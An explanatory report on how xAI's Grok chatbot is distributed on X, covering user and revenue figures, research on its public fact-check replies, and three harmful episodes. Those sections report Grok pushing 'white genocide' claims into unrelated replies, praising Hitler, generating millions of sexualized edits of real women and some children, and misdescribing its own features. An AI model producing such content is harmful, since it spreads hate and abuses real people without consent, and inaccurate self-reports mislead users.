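# Grok on X: how xAI distributes its chatbot through a social network

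## From a paid feature to a free one, and what X gives xAI in return

Grok is a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded its developer, the artificial intelligence company xAI, in March 2023, a few months after he bought the social network Twitter. He renamed the network X in July 2023. xAI and X were separate companies then, but Musk ran both, and paying X subscribers were the first members of the public to try Grok, in November 2023.

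Two mergers have since brought xAI and X into SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. xAI bought X on March 28, 2025, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX bought the combined business on February 2, 2026, and sold shares to the public for the first time in June. Because Musk controlled both buyer and seller each time, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for the share sale, restates the company's past accounts to include xAI and X. The 2024 revenue it gives for SpaceX's AI business therefore already includes X's advertising, which makes the figures easier to compare.

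xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its third-quarter report, refers to the company's "SI products" and mentions that it is evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company. This report uses the older name, xAI, for all periods below.

### How access widened

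xAI described the Grok of November 2023 as "a very early beta product", the result of two months of training, and gave it to a limited group of Premium subscribers. Premium is X's main paid subscription; a dearer tier, Premium+, sits above it. Once the preview ended, xAI reserved the chatbot for Premium+. On March 26, 2024, Musk announced that ordinary Premium subscribers would get it too. Britain and the European Union followed in May, the EU after a review by its regulators.

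Free accounts got access to Grok on December 6, 2024, with limits of ten messages every two hours and three image analyses a day. For its first thirteen months, Grok had been a reason to pay for X. Charging for a chatbot at launch was unusual, since OpenAI had offered ChatGPT free from its first day in 2022. The paywall kept Grok's audience to a small fraction of the X app's users.

The next model, Grok 3, went through the same stages much faster. xAI released it on February 17, 2025, to Premium+ subscribers and to buyers of SuperGrok, a new subscription to Grok alone. Within hours X raised the price of Premium+ from $22 to $40 a month. Three days later xAI gave Grok 3 to free users for what it called a "short time", and it never withdrew that access. After that, anyone with a free account could use Grok, and an X subscription bought better access (SpaceX lists "priority Grok interactions"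 among the benefits).

In the same winter, xAI made Grok available without X. It released a Grok website and an iPhone app in December 2024, at first as a test in Australia, and opened the app to the rest of the world on January 9, 2025. An Android version followed in February. Since then, the total number of Grok users has differed from the number who use Grok on X.

### Grok inside the app

The chat tool is the simplest form of Grok on X. A user taps the Grok icon, types a question and reads the answer, much as in any other chatbot. xAI and X then began to show Grok's output in places where users had not opened a chat.

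X started with news. Its Explore page lists subjects that many people are posting about, and human editors used to write the short descriptions that went with them. On April 4, 2024, X gave that job to Grok, which generated a headline and a summary. Almost at once, the page carried a false headline about an Iranian missile attack on Israel. Iran did fire on Israel about ten days later, so the headline is easy to misremember as a scoop. The method was mainly at fault. Grok drew its summaries from posts, and when enough accounts repeat a rumor, such a system turns it into something that looks like a news report from X itself. An editor might have checked whether any news organization had the story, but X had removed that step.

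A button that explains posts arrived in December 2024, around the same time as the free tier. Pressing the small Grok icon on a post opens an answer that might identify the event the post refers to or explain a joke, and the reader can then ask further questions. xAI presented the button as a way to find context and follow events as they happen.

The button is much less risky than the news summaries in one respect, because only the person who presses it sees the result. A wrong explanation misleads one reader, who at least knows that a chatbot wrote it, while a false headline on Explore reaches everyone who opens the page. In March 2025, xAI made Grok's output more public again by letting users tag the @grok account and get an answer that anyone could read. X later rebuilt its recommendation feed on Grok's architecture.

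### How many people use it

SpaceX published user numbers for two dates in its prospectus. The shares in the table are simple divisions of its figures.

| | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users of X or Grok | about 520 million | about 550 million |
| Of these, users of Grok's AI features | about 89 million | about 117 million |
| Share using Grok's AI features | 17% | 21% |
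| Paying subscribers, all kinds | about 4.9 million | about 6.3 million |
| Of these, subscribers to X | about 4.1 million | about 4.4 million |
| Of these, subscribers to Grok itself | about 0.9 million | about 1.9 million |

The 550 million in the top row is a total for Grok and X together. SpaceX defines a monthly active user as someone with a registered account who used either service, in a browser or a mobile app, at least once in the past 30 days. It compares sign-ins to try to avoid counting people who use both services twice, and it calls the result an estimate. Social Media Today, a trade publication, treated the figure as the number of X users and noted that it was below the 600 million X had claimed for two years. If anything, the gap is wider, since some of the 550 million may use Grok and never open X.

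For the same reason, the 21% is only an upper limit on the share of X's users who use Grok, though Social Media Today reported it as the share itself. If *s* million people used Grok's own website or apps and never used X, then X had 550 − *s* million users, of whom 117 − *s* million used Grok. The share, (117 − *s*)/(550 − *s*), falls as *s* grows. SpaceX does not give *s*, but if it were 40, for example, the share would be 77 out of 510, or 15%. Even that lower figure would include people who are on X but chat with Grok in its separate app.

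The 117 million figure is also biased in the other direction. SpaceX counts users of Grok's features by the source of the requests that reach its servers, so someone who only reads a public answer that another person requested is presumably not counted. The figure is best read as the number of people who asked Grok for something or pressed a button that did. The number who have read its output on X is probably much larger.

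Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX refers to its 550 million "monthly active AI users across Grok and X", but by its own count, nearly four-fifths of them had used none of Grok's AI features that month.

Grok still grew quickly over the quarter. Its users rose by 28 million, or almost a third, while the combined total rose by 30 million, or 6%. The similar increases could mean that nearly all the newcomers came for Grok, but they are equally consistent with existing X users trying the chatbot for the first time while other people joined X for other reasons.

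### What X supplies

SpaceX, which owns X, says in its prospectus that the social network "serves as a foundational distribution and data engine for the AI ecosystem".

X distributes Grok mostly by giving it screen space. The maker of a new chatbot normally has to persuade people to visit a website or install an app, but Grok appears in an app that hundreds of millions of people already have. SpaceX calls Grok's icon there prominent and says in a caption that Grok holds "front and center real estate" in the app. The company plans to embed Grok further, in search, user support and personalization. Even with this placement, the figures above show that at least 79% of the combined user base did not use Grok in a given month, more than two years after its launch and more than a year after it became free.

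The data has two uses. During training, posts are part of the text a model learns from, and they shape its general knowledge and manner. When a user asks a question, Grok can also search X for current posts and use them in its answer, with no retraining. SpaceX argues that this second use gives Grok fresher and more relevant answers than its rivals, and that it helps the model find the truth by "grounding outputs in up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints". The claim about freshness is easy to accept, because people often post about an event before anyone has written an article on it, and X controls access to the posts. The claim about truth is much weaker. Fresh posts during a crisis are full of rumor, and the false headline of April 2024 is what one would expect from a system that treated them as reliable.

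SpaceX reports a flow of about 350 million posts a day. Social Media Today compared this with the 500 million that X reported in 2023, of which 300 million were reposts and quotes. The two figures probably do not measure the same thing, because SpaceX's definition of "daily posts" includes users' interactions with Grok as well as posts, replies, reposts and quotes on X, and may include AI-generated posts. The stream meant to keep Grok in touch with human conversation therefore contains some of Grok's own writing, and SpaceX does not say how much.

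X also earns money from advertising, subscriptions and data licenses sold to other companies. The AI business, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, up from $2.6 billion in 2024. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, the AI business without X's advertising made up 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. SpaceX's total revenue was $18.7 billion, so that share was about $1.25 billion. That leaves roughly $1.95 billion from advertising, or three-fifths of the AI business's revenue.

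SpaceX reports that revenue from X and Grok subscriptions together grew by $365 million from 2024 to 2025. Some press accounts mistakenly gave that figure as the total subscription revenue for 2025. Data licensing revenue grew by $88 million and advertising revenue by $116 million. SpaceX also reports $412 million of additional infrastructure and cloud computing costs, which it attributes to the increase in subscriber revenue. On those numbers, the new subscriptions brought in less than the extra computing cost. The AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, mostly because it spent $5.1 billion on research and development.

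The subscriber counts of 4.9 million and 6.3 million are both correct, the first for December and the second for March. Both combine X's subscribers with Grok's. Some X subscribers may not be paying for Grok, since Premium also offers fewer advertisements and other features. SpaceX gives no estimate of how many people buy Premium for the chatbot.

### Whether X is still the main channel

Most users probably still come across Grok on X, though SpaceX has not published the figures that would confirm this. X's share of paying subscribers fell from 84% in December 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over those three months, X added about 300,000 subscribers, while Grok's own plans added about a million. Part of that million came from SuperGrok Lite, a basic-access tier included in the March count but not the December one, so not all of the increase came from people paying the full SuperGrok price of $30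 a month.

xAI has also changed where it launches things. In 2023 a new Grok model meant a new feature for X subscribers. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it offered the model first in Grok Build, its tool for programmers, in the code editor Cursor, and in the console through which developers connect Grok to their own software. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor the following month. Programmers pay for heavy use, and a social network is not an obvious place to find them.

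The larger change is in revenue, and little of it has to do with Grok's users on X. While the AI business consisted mainly of X and Grok, its revenue hardly changed, going from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. In that first quarter, subscription revenue rose $177 million from a year earlier, but advertising revenue fell $100 million, which SpaceX attributed to rebuilding its advertising system.

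Revenue then rose sharply. ICT Business' news roundup *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* reported $2.6 billion for the second quarter and attributed it to new cloud agreements and subscription growth. Under the cloud agreements, other companies, including Anthropic and Google, rent computing capacity from SpaceX. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion, more than nine times the figure a year earlier. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases, the Cursor acquisition and Grok as the sources, and notes that AI revenue had passed that of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

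Grok cannot have accounted for much of the roughly $6.7 billion rise in revenue between the first and third quarters. To get even a tenth of that from new subscriptions at $30 a month, xAI would have needed about 7.5 million more subscribers. In March it had 6.3 million in total, and most of them paid for X.

Cory Johnson of Epistrophy Capital Research, quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), thinks SpaceX has computers to rent out because Grok has failed to impress in a crowded market. He welcomes the rental income for now but thinks renting is a poorer business in the long term. Morningstar is more positive. It argues that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the last firm SpaceX would rent Grok's training servers to, and it concludes from the deal that the servers are valuable in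 their own right. The two disagree about whether this is good news for shareholders, but neither treats Grok's place on X as the main source of the AI business's value, and the revenue figures support that view.

xAI has meanwhile brought out a product that owes little to the timeline. Grok Bot, which it released as a beta on August 11, 2026, consists of software agents that share a computer in the cloud, sign in to apps and websites, and carry out tasks there. Several can run at once and send one another messages.

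## Grok's public replies: who asks, what for, and how accurate the answers are

Around March 7, 2025, the @grok account began answering X users who mentioned it in a public post. "@grok is this true?" soon became the most common message to the chatbot and a joke well beyond X. Several research groups have since collected these exchanges, which anyone can look up, unlike private chats on X.

### How a tagged reply works

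A user who doubts or does not understand a post mentions @grok in a reply to it. Grok reads the question and the post above it. According to X's *About Grok*, it can also search public posts and the web before it answers. The @grok account then posts the answer under the question.

When someone tags Grok in a thread, other people can see the question and the answer, unlike in a private chat. They include the person whose post is being doubted. Any of them can argue with the answer, quote it against an opponent, or rephrase the question and ask again. The help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information", but people reading a thread have no particular reason to open that page.

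Grok's early answers about its own new tagging feature were not always accurate. heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported that Grok said users could continue a public conversation without tagging it again, but it did not reply when heise tried this. Grok also listed eleven languages in which it could reply. The list did not include Hindi or Arabic, though both were among the five most common languages of tagged questions that spring.

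Tagging Grok was free for a year, until March 12, 2026, when users without a subscription who tagged it began to receive a notice that the feature was for Premium and Premium+ subscribers only, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). They could still use the chat tool. X did not explain the change. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, suggested that the company wanted either to cut costs or to restrain the chatbot. The rule now seems narrower. By October 2026, Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, described it as a limit that applies at times of high demand. The large studies below all collected their data before March 2026, when anyone could tag Grok.

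### Who asks, and what for

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, found that an average of about 23,000 posts an hour, or 3.9 million a week, tagged Grok between August and November 2025. Grok answered 62% of these posts.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people wanted from Grok. The study matched a random sample of Grok's replies from the feature's first twelve weeks to the posts that prompted them, for a total of 169,137 pairs. Four in five prompts were replies to existing posts. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. Requests for information, such as the name of a film or of a person in a photograph, made up 36.6%, and requests to verify a claim made up 17.8%. Debate accounted for 12.5% and humor for 9.9%. These percentages are approximate, because two research assistants who labeled 500 of the pairs by hand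 agreed with the model fairly well but far from perfectly.

Other researchers got different figures for fact-checking. Mei and colleagues put it at 21.7% of interactions, while *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports 7.6% for Grok and Perplexity, a rival company's bot that also answers on X. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. For example, Mei and colleagues let one exchange count under several categories, and a request for information can easily also be a challenge to someone's claim.

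People also use Grok against each other in arguments, which has no real equivalent in a private chat. Mei and colleagues classified 41,735 exchanges by the role Grok played. It was an all-purpose source of information in 34.6% of them, while three argumentative roles together made up 42.8%. In 19.4% of exchanges, the user wanted support for a position, often against another user. In 12.2% Grok was itself the opponent, and in 11.2% it settled a disputed question of fact.

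Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users in their sample asked Grok only once, and they call adoption "widespread but shallow". That description is probably too strong, because someone who tagged Grok ten times that spring could easily appear in the sample only once. The true share of one-time users must be lower, though the sample cannot show by how much.

In their data, only 11% of one-time users and 13% of repeat users had verified accounts, and on X a verification badge generally comes with a paid subscription. If X had already limited replies to Premium subscribers in 2025, it would have turned away nearly nine in ten of the people asking.

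Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while users who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both bots operate on X, so the makeup of its audience cannot explain the difference. Users from both parties mostly asked about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, so Grok's ratings often went against the party whose supporters used it most.

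### How many people see the answers

Very few people see a typical reply. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues, who checked after 48 hours, found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started the same conversations. Users tend to tag Grok deep in a thread and hours after it began, when most readers have moved on. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which assembled more than a million posts from threads involving the bot, found that Grok's replies drew 37.5% fewer responses than human replies in the same conversation.

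Bobek and colleagues conclude that the reply mainly serves the person who asked for it. That is true of the typical reply, but a few reach large audiences, which raised the average in Mei and colleagues' data to 147 views, seven times the median. Grok was posting about 13,000 replies an hour, so at that average its replies would have received roughly 46 million views a day, a large audience for any publisher.

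### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The study's results changed substantially between the February 2026 draft and a September version, whose figures Wack and Warren report.

| | February 2026 draft | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, in English | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
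| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok did clearly worse than a second fact-checker would have on the February figures, but on the September figures the gap is 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from no gap in a sample of 188 posts. Articles that cite the 54.5% as proof that Grok is unreliable are out of date, and many of them do not mention the 64.0% beside it.

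The 57.9% figure doesn't measure Grok's accuracy either. The raters could choose true, false or uncertain, and they often disagreed with each other, which suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge. The researchers used only posts that both bots had answered, so the 188 posts weren't a random sample of what people ask about. The total also doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement, even though two fact-checkers who choose "false" and "uncertain" are much closer than a fact-checker and a bot that choose "false" and "true".

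*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) also cites a finding from an early draft that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. Community Notes is X's system of volunteer corrections, which appear on a post only when raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In the February draft, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts they had both rated.

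The same draft includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. The experiment can show that the fact-checks themselves changed beliefs, but not that they do so in a heated thread, where the reader may have tagged Grok to win an argument and Grok's name is always on the answer.

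### Why Grok's verdict is not a measure of truth

Wack and Warren took a tenth of the questions to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", 47,899 in all. They left out deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies. Of the remaining posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true.

The paper concludes that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. If so, that matters because most fact-checking looks only for falsehoods. But the paper measured how often Grok answered "true", and the nearly even split doesn't by itself show whether those answers were right, since random guessing would have produced almost the same figure.

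To check that Grok was not answering at random, Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity's model. Among the posts it could resolve, that model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both models search the web and may rely on the same mistaken article, and Wack and Warren acknowledge that shared errors would inflate the agreement. Community Notes displayed 171 human-written notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and 98 of them said the post's central claim was false. Nobody has established whether Grok or the notes were right in those cases.

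Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or linked to one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without mentioning any source. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort the questions, and it classed almost a quarter as jokes, taunts or something other than a real request.

### Speed, languages and fewer quarrels

Wack and Warren also checked the same posts for Community Notes. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, but X displayed one on only 3.3%. Even among the posts that Grok judged false, X displayed a note on only 7.0%. Part of the explanation is that X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, even if raters find them helpful, and volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on these posts. Grok may therefore be the only part of X that publicly confirms a true post to someone who doubts it.

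Grok is also much faster. In early 2026 its median answer came 59 seconds after the question, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question about the post. The comparison favors Grok somewhat because it counts time only from when someone asks. In the sample of Bobek and colleagues, the median request for verification came six hours after the post, when many people had already read it. Even so, on 85.7% of the posts that eventually received a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

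About half of all tagged questions are in languages other than English, while Community Notes concentrates on English. Grok's accuracy in those languages is less clear, because Renault and colleagues studied only English requests.

Invoking Grok can also protect people from insults, which they often get when they correct strangers on X and which some stay silent to avoid. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that invoked Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election fraud. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 self-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those invoking Grok had.

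The study's design probably exaggerates this contrast. Caramancion counted a simple "@grok is this true?" as a correction, and a question provokes people less than a flat contradiction does. He also required each correction to have received at least one reply. Grok's own answer could have met that condition, so some of these posts may have had hardly any human readers. Some of the anger may also have gone to Grok instead of the user. Mei and colleagues found criticism of the bot in 7.9% of exchanges, including accusations that it served Musk or that the mainstream media had captured it.

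### Breaking news

Grok is least dependable in the first hours of an event, when reliable sources are scarce. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, drew more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined the 312 answers Grok gave after users tagged it 353 times about the video. Some answers contradicted each other within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited lettering that was not in the video.

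The 31 percent error rate covers only one video, which DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, picked out from about 130,000 Grok posts on the war. It does not measure how often Grok was wrong about the war in general. DFRLab also found more than 170 answers in which Grok consistently declined to confirm a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. The airport case is better evidence of inconsistency, because a user who asked once got a confident answer and could not have known that the next person would get the opposite one.

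Searching for current news does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Grok accepted another fake video, of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, partly because CNN and other outlets were correctly reporting Iranian strikes on Israel, though those reports had nothing to do with the video.

Grok kept making similar mistakes in 2026. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists false answers about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news, though he thinks its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

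Grok's answers improve once a person has published a fact-check. In the airport case, Grok started citing the Community Note within about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times to call the video fake, although a few answers were still wrong. The British charity Full Fact, which questioned chatbots directly rather than by tagging them in replies, found that Grok correctly identified AI-made images of Earth after Full Fact had published an article about them.

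There is similar evidence from the wider war that began in February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 replies, in 17 languages, in which Grok cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that ASL19 runs. Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Some users dismissed footage of the strike as old material from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok could point them to Factnameh's work tracing the footage to the school. The count favors Grok's better answers because it includes only replies that cited a fact-checker, and ASL19 acknowledges that Grok missed manipulated material elsewhere.

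### A possible cost to Community Notes

If Grok relies on people to check new claims, it matters whether it discourages them from doing so. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used three months of data from before the launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

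A projection like this cannot separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes in the spring of 2025. Renault and colleagues saw the same fall and suspect that users treat the bot as a substitute, but they do not claim to have shown this. Volunteers also had other reasons to lose interest. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), X attaches only about 10% of notes to posts, so ordinary readers never see most of the contributors' work.

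Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of Grok questions a post received and its chances of getting a note request or a helpful note. This is some evidence against the idea that a Grok answer makes readers feel a note is unnecessary. But volunteers could still gradually stop visiting Community Notes because Grok has become the usual place to ask.

Newer data will be harder to interpret because X began admitting AI programs as note writers in September 2025. By January 2026 they were writing about 18% of all notes rated helpful, so the total number of helpful notes can now hold steady while people write fewer of them.

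## When Grok's public posts caused harm: three episodes

Most of Grok's wrong answers mislead a few people in one thread. But in each of three episodes since May 2025, the @grok account posted the same kind of harmful material across many threads before xAI stopped it.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On May 14, 2025, people who tagged Grok about subjects such as a baseball player's salary got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized campaign of killing. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often promoted the claim, which a South African court had dismissed as imaginary that February. In some replies, Grok described the claim as disputed, while in others it wrote that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. By the next day the replies had stopped, and many had disappeared from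 X.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that Grok receives before any user's message. According to xAI, the change told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic and had bypassed the usual review. The company did not name the person responsible or publish the wording. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

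The explanation fits what users saw, because an inserted instruction could make a behavior appear overnight and vanish within a day, which a habit learned in training would not normally do. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the change was unauthorized. In February 2025, users had found an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee for that change too. If both accounts are right, twice in three months a single employee was able to change what Grok told everyone on X.

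When a user tags Grok, xAI's software combines the system prompt with the thread and the question, and sends it all to the model. Every tagged question gets the same system prompt, so an edit takes effect with the next reply, in every thread and language, without retraining. Because the model reads the prompt alongside every question, an instruction about South Africa can lead Grok to bring up South Africa in an answer about baseball. Once someone notices the problem, a correction to the prompt takes effect just as fast.

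### July 2025: praise for Hitler

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Two days later, the company added a line to the published system prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

On July 8, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would best deal with an account that seemed to celebrate children's deaths in floods in Texas. Grok named Adolf Hitler. In other replies, it linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people and called itself "MechaHitler". When other users asked, it also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minneapolis.

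xAI removed the new line that evening, deleted posts and suspended Grok's text replies for a time. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, which had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's government said it would report the chatbot to the European Commission.

On July 12, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and gave a different cause. It said that a software update had added old instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. They told Grok to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist posts in the threads it read. The company removed the old code and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. Musk had already said that Grok had been "too compliant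 to user prompts".

The old instructions explain why Grok took on the tone of the people around it, but they mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler. That material came from the model's training and the posts it was reading. Better training might have made Grok refuse, so xAI was too quick to say the model was not at fault. The monitoring team that xAI promised in May did not prevent 16 hours of such replies either. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured that autumn, Grok would have posted about 200,000 replies in that time, most of them on harmless subjects.

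### What the published prompts let outsiders check

xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the site keeps a dated record of every change. Outsiders could therefore find the "politically incorrect" line within days and see when xAI took it out. The prompts have also become evidence in court. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, an Associated Press report, describes how Virginia's lawsuit of November 2026 uses them. The lawsuit quotes instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and argues that they put minimal restrictions on sexual content.

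However, nobody outside xAI can confirm that its servers send the published text to the model. In the July episode, the instructions that xAI eventually blamed were not the ones outsiders had been reading on GitHub. The published files also omit the model's training, any filters on its output and the names of the people who approve changes. Anyone reading the files that week would have suspected the "politically incorrect" line. It may have contributed, but outsiders could not recreate the exact combination of prompt, software and threads to check.

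### Sexualized edits of real people's photographs

By May 2025, some X users had found that Grok would undress women in photographs when asked in a reply. In August, xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for adult content on Grok's own website. According to Virginia's lawsuit, Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December.

Requests then rose sharply. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Many users tagged Grok under photographs of women, and in some cases children, and asked it to remove clothing or change the pose. Grok posted the results publicly in the same thread.

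Three groups estimated how much of this output was sexual. They include the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which studies online abuse, and AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates AI systems. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's detailed counts, and AI Forensics gives its own figures in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

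| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images examined | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000, with no filter for content |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexual poses, revealing clothing or suggestive fluids, for men, women and children | People in minimal attire |
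| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million | No estimate |

The definitions probably account for much of the difference. The Times counted only images of women and chose a cautious figure, while CCDH included men and counted swimwear. The Times' 1.8 million is safer to quote. It is not a count of victims, since some of the pictures may have shown invented people or users who had uploaded photographs of themselves. But 95% of the requests that AI Forensics collected were replies to other people's posts, so probably only a small minority of the images showed the users who requested them.

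CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000 from them. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen it. AI Forensics' 2% figure is a different measure, covering everyone Google's Gemini model classified as looking 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

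### What X and xAI restricted

On January 8, X limited image requests to the @grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the limit "simply made that generation profitable", but it also greatly reduced the number of images, as Conger and colleagues reported. If subscribers kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by nearly four-fifths. Subscribers could still make the images, however, and free users could still edit pictures elsewhere in X and in Grok's own app.

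X went further on January 14, announcing that the @grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire made up less than 10% of Grok's images on January 13 and 14, down from about half at the end of December, so X had probably begun tightening its safeguards before it announced them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

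The January rules did not cover Grok's separate website and app. In March, xAI restricted image generation there to paying subscribers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported in June that sexualised deepfakes were still on Grok. It quoted deepfake specialist Henry Ajder, who said Grok and X had made some changes but still fell short of other mainstream tools.

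### Official responses

Governments responded within days. French ministers called the images illegal on January 2, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026), and prosecutors later searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider investigation. India told X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review Grok's technology, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok but restored access by February 1. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. In June, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law.

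In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14 and then sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which the California Department of Justice summarizes in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to the company on January 23, asking it, among other things, to let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

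Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over altered photographs that included pictures of her as a child. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported her claim that xAI had failed to remove the images when she asked. Three teenagers from Tennessee and the city of Baltimore also sued in March. GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reported that the city accused xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people.

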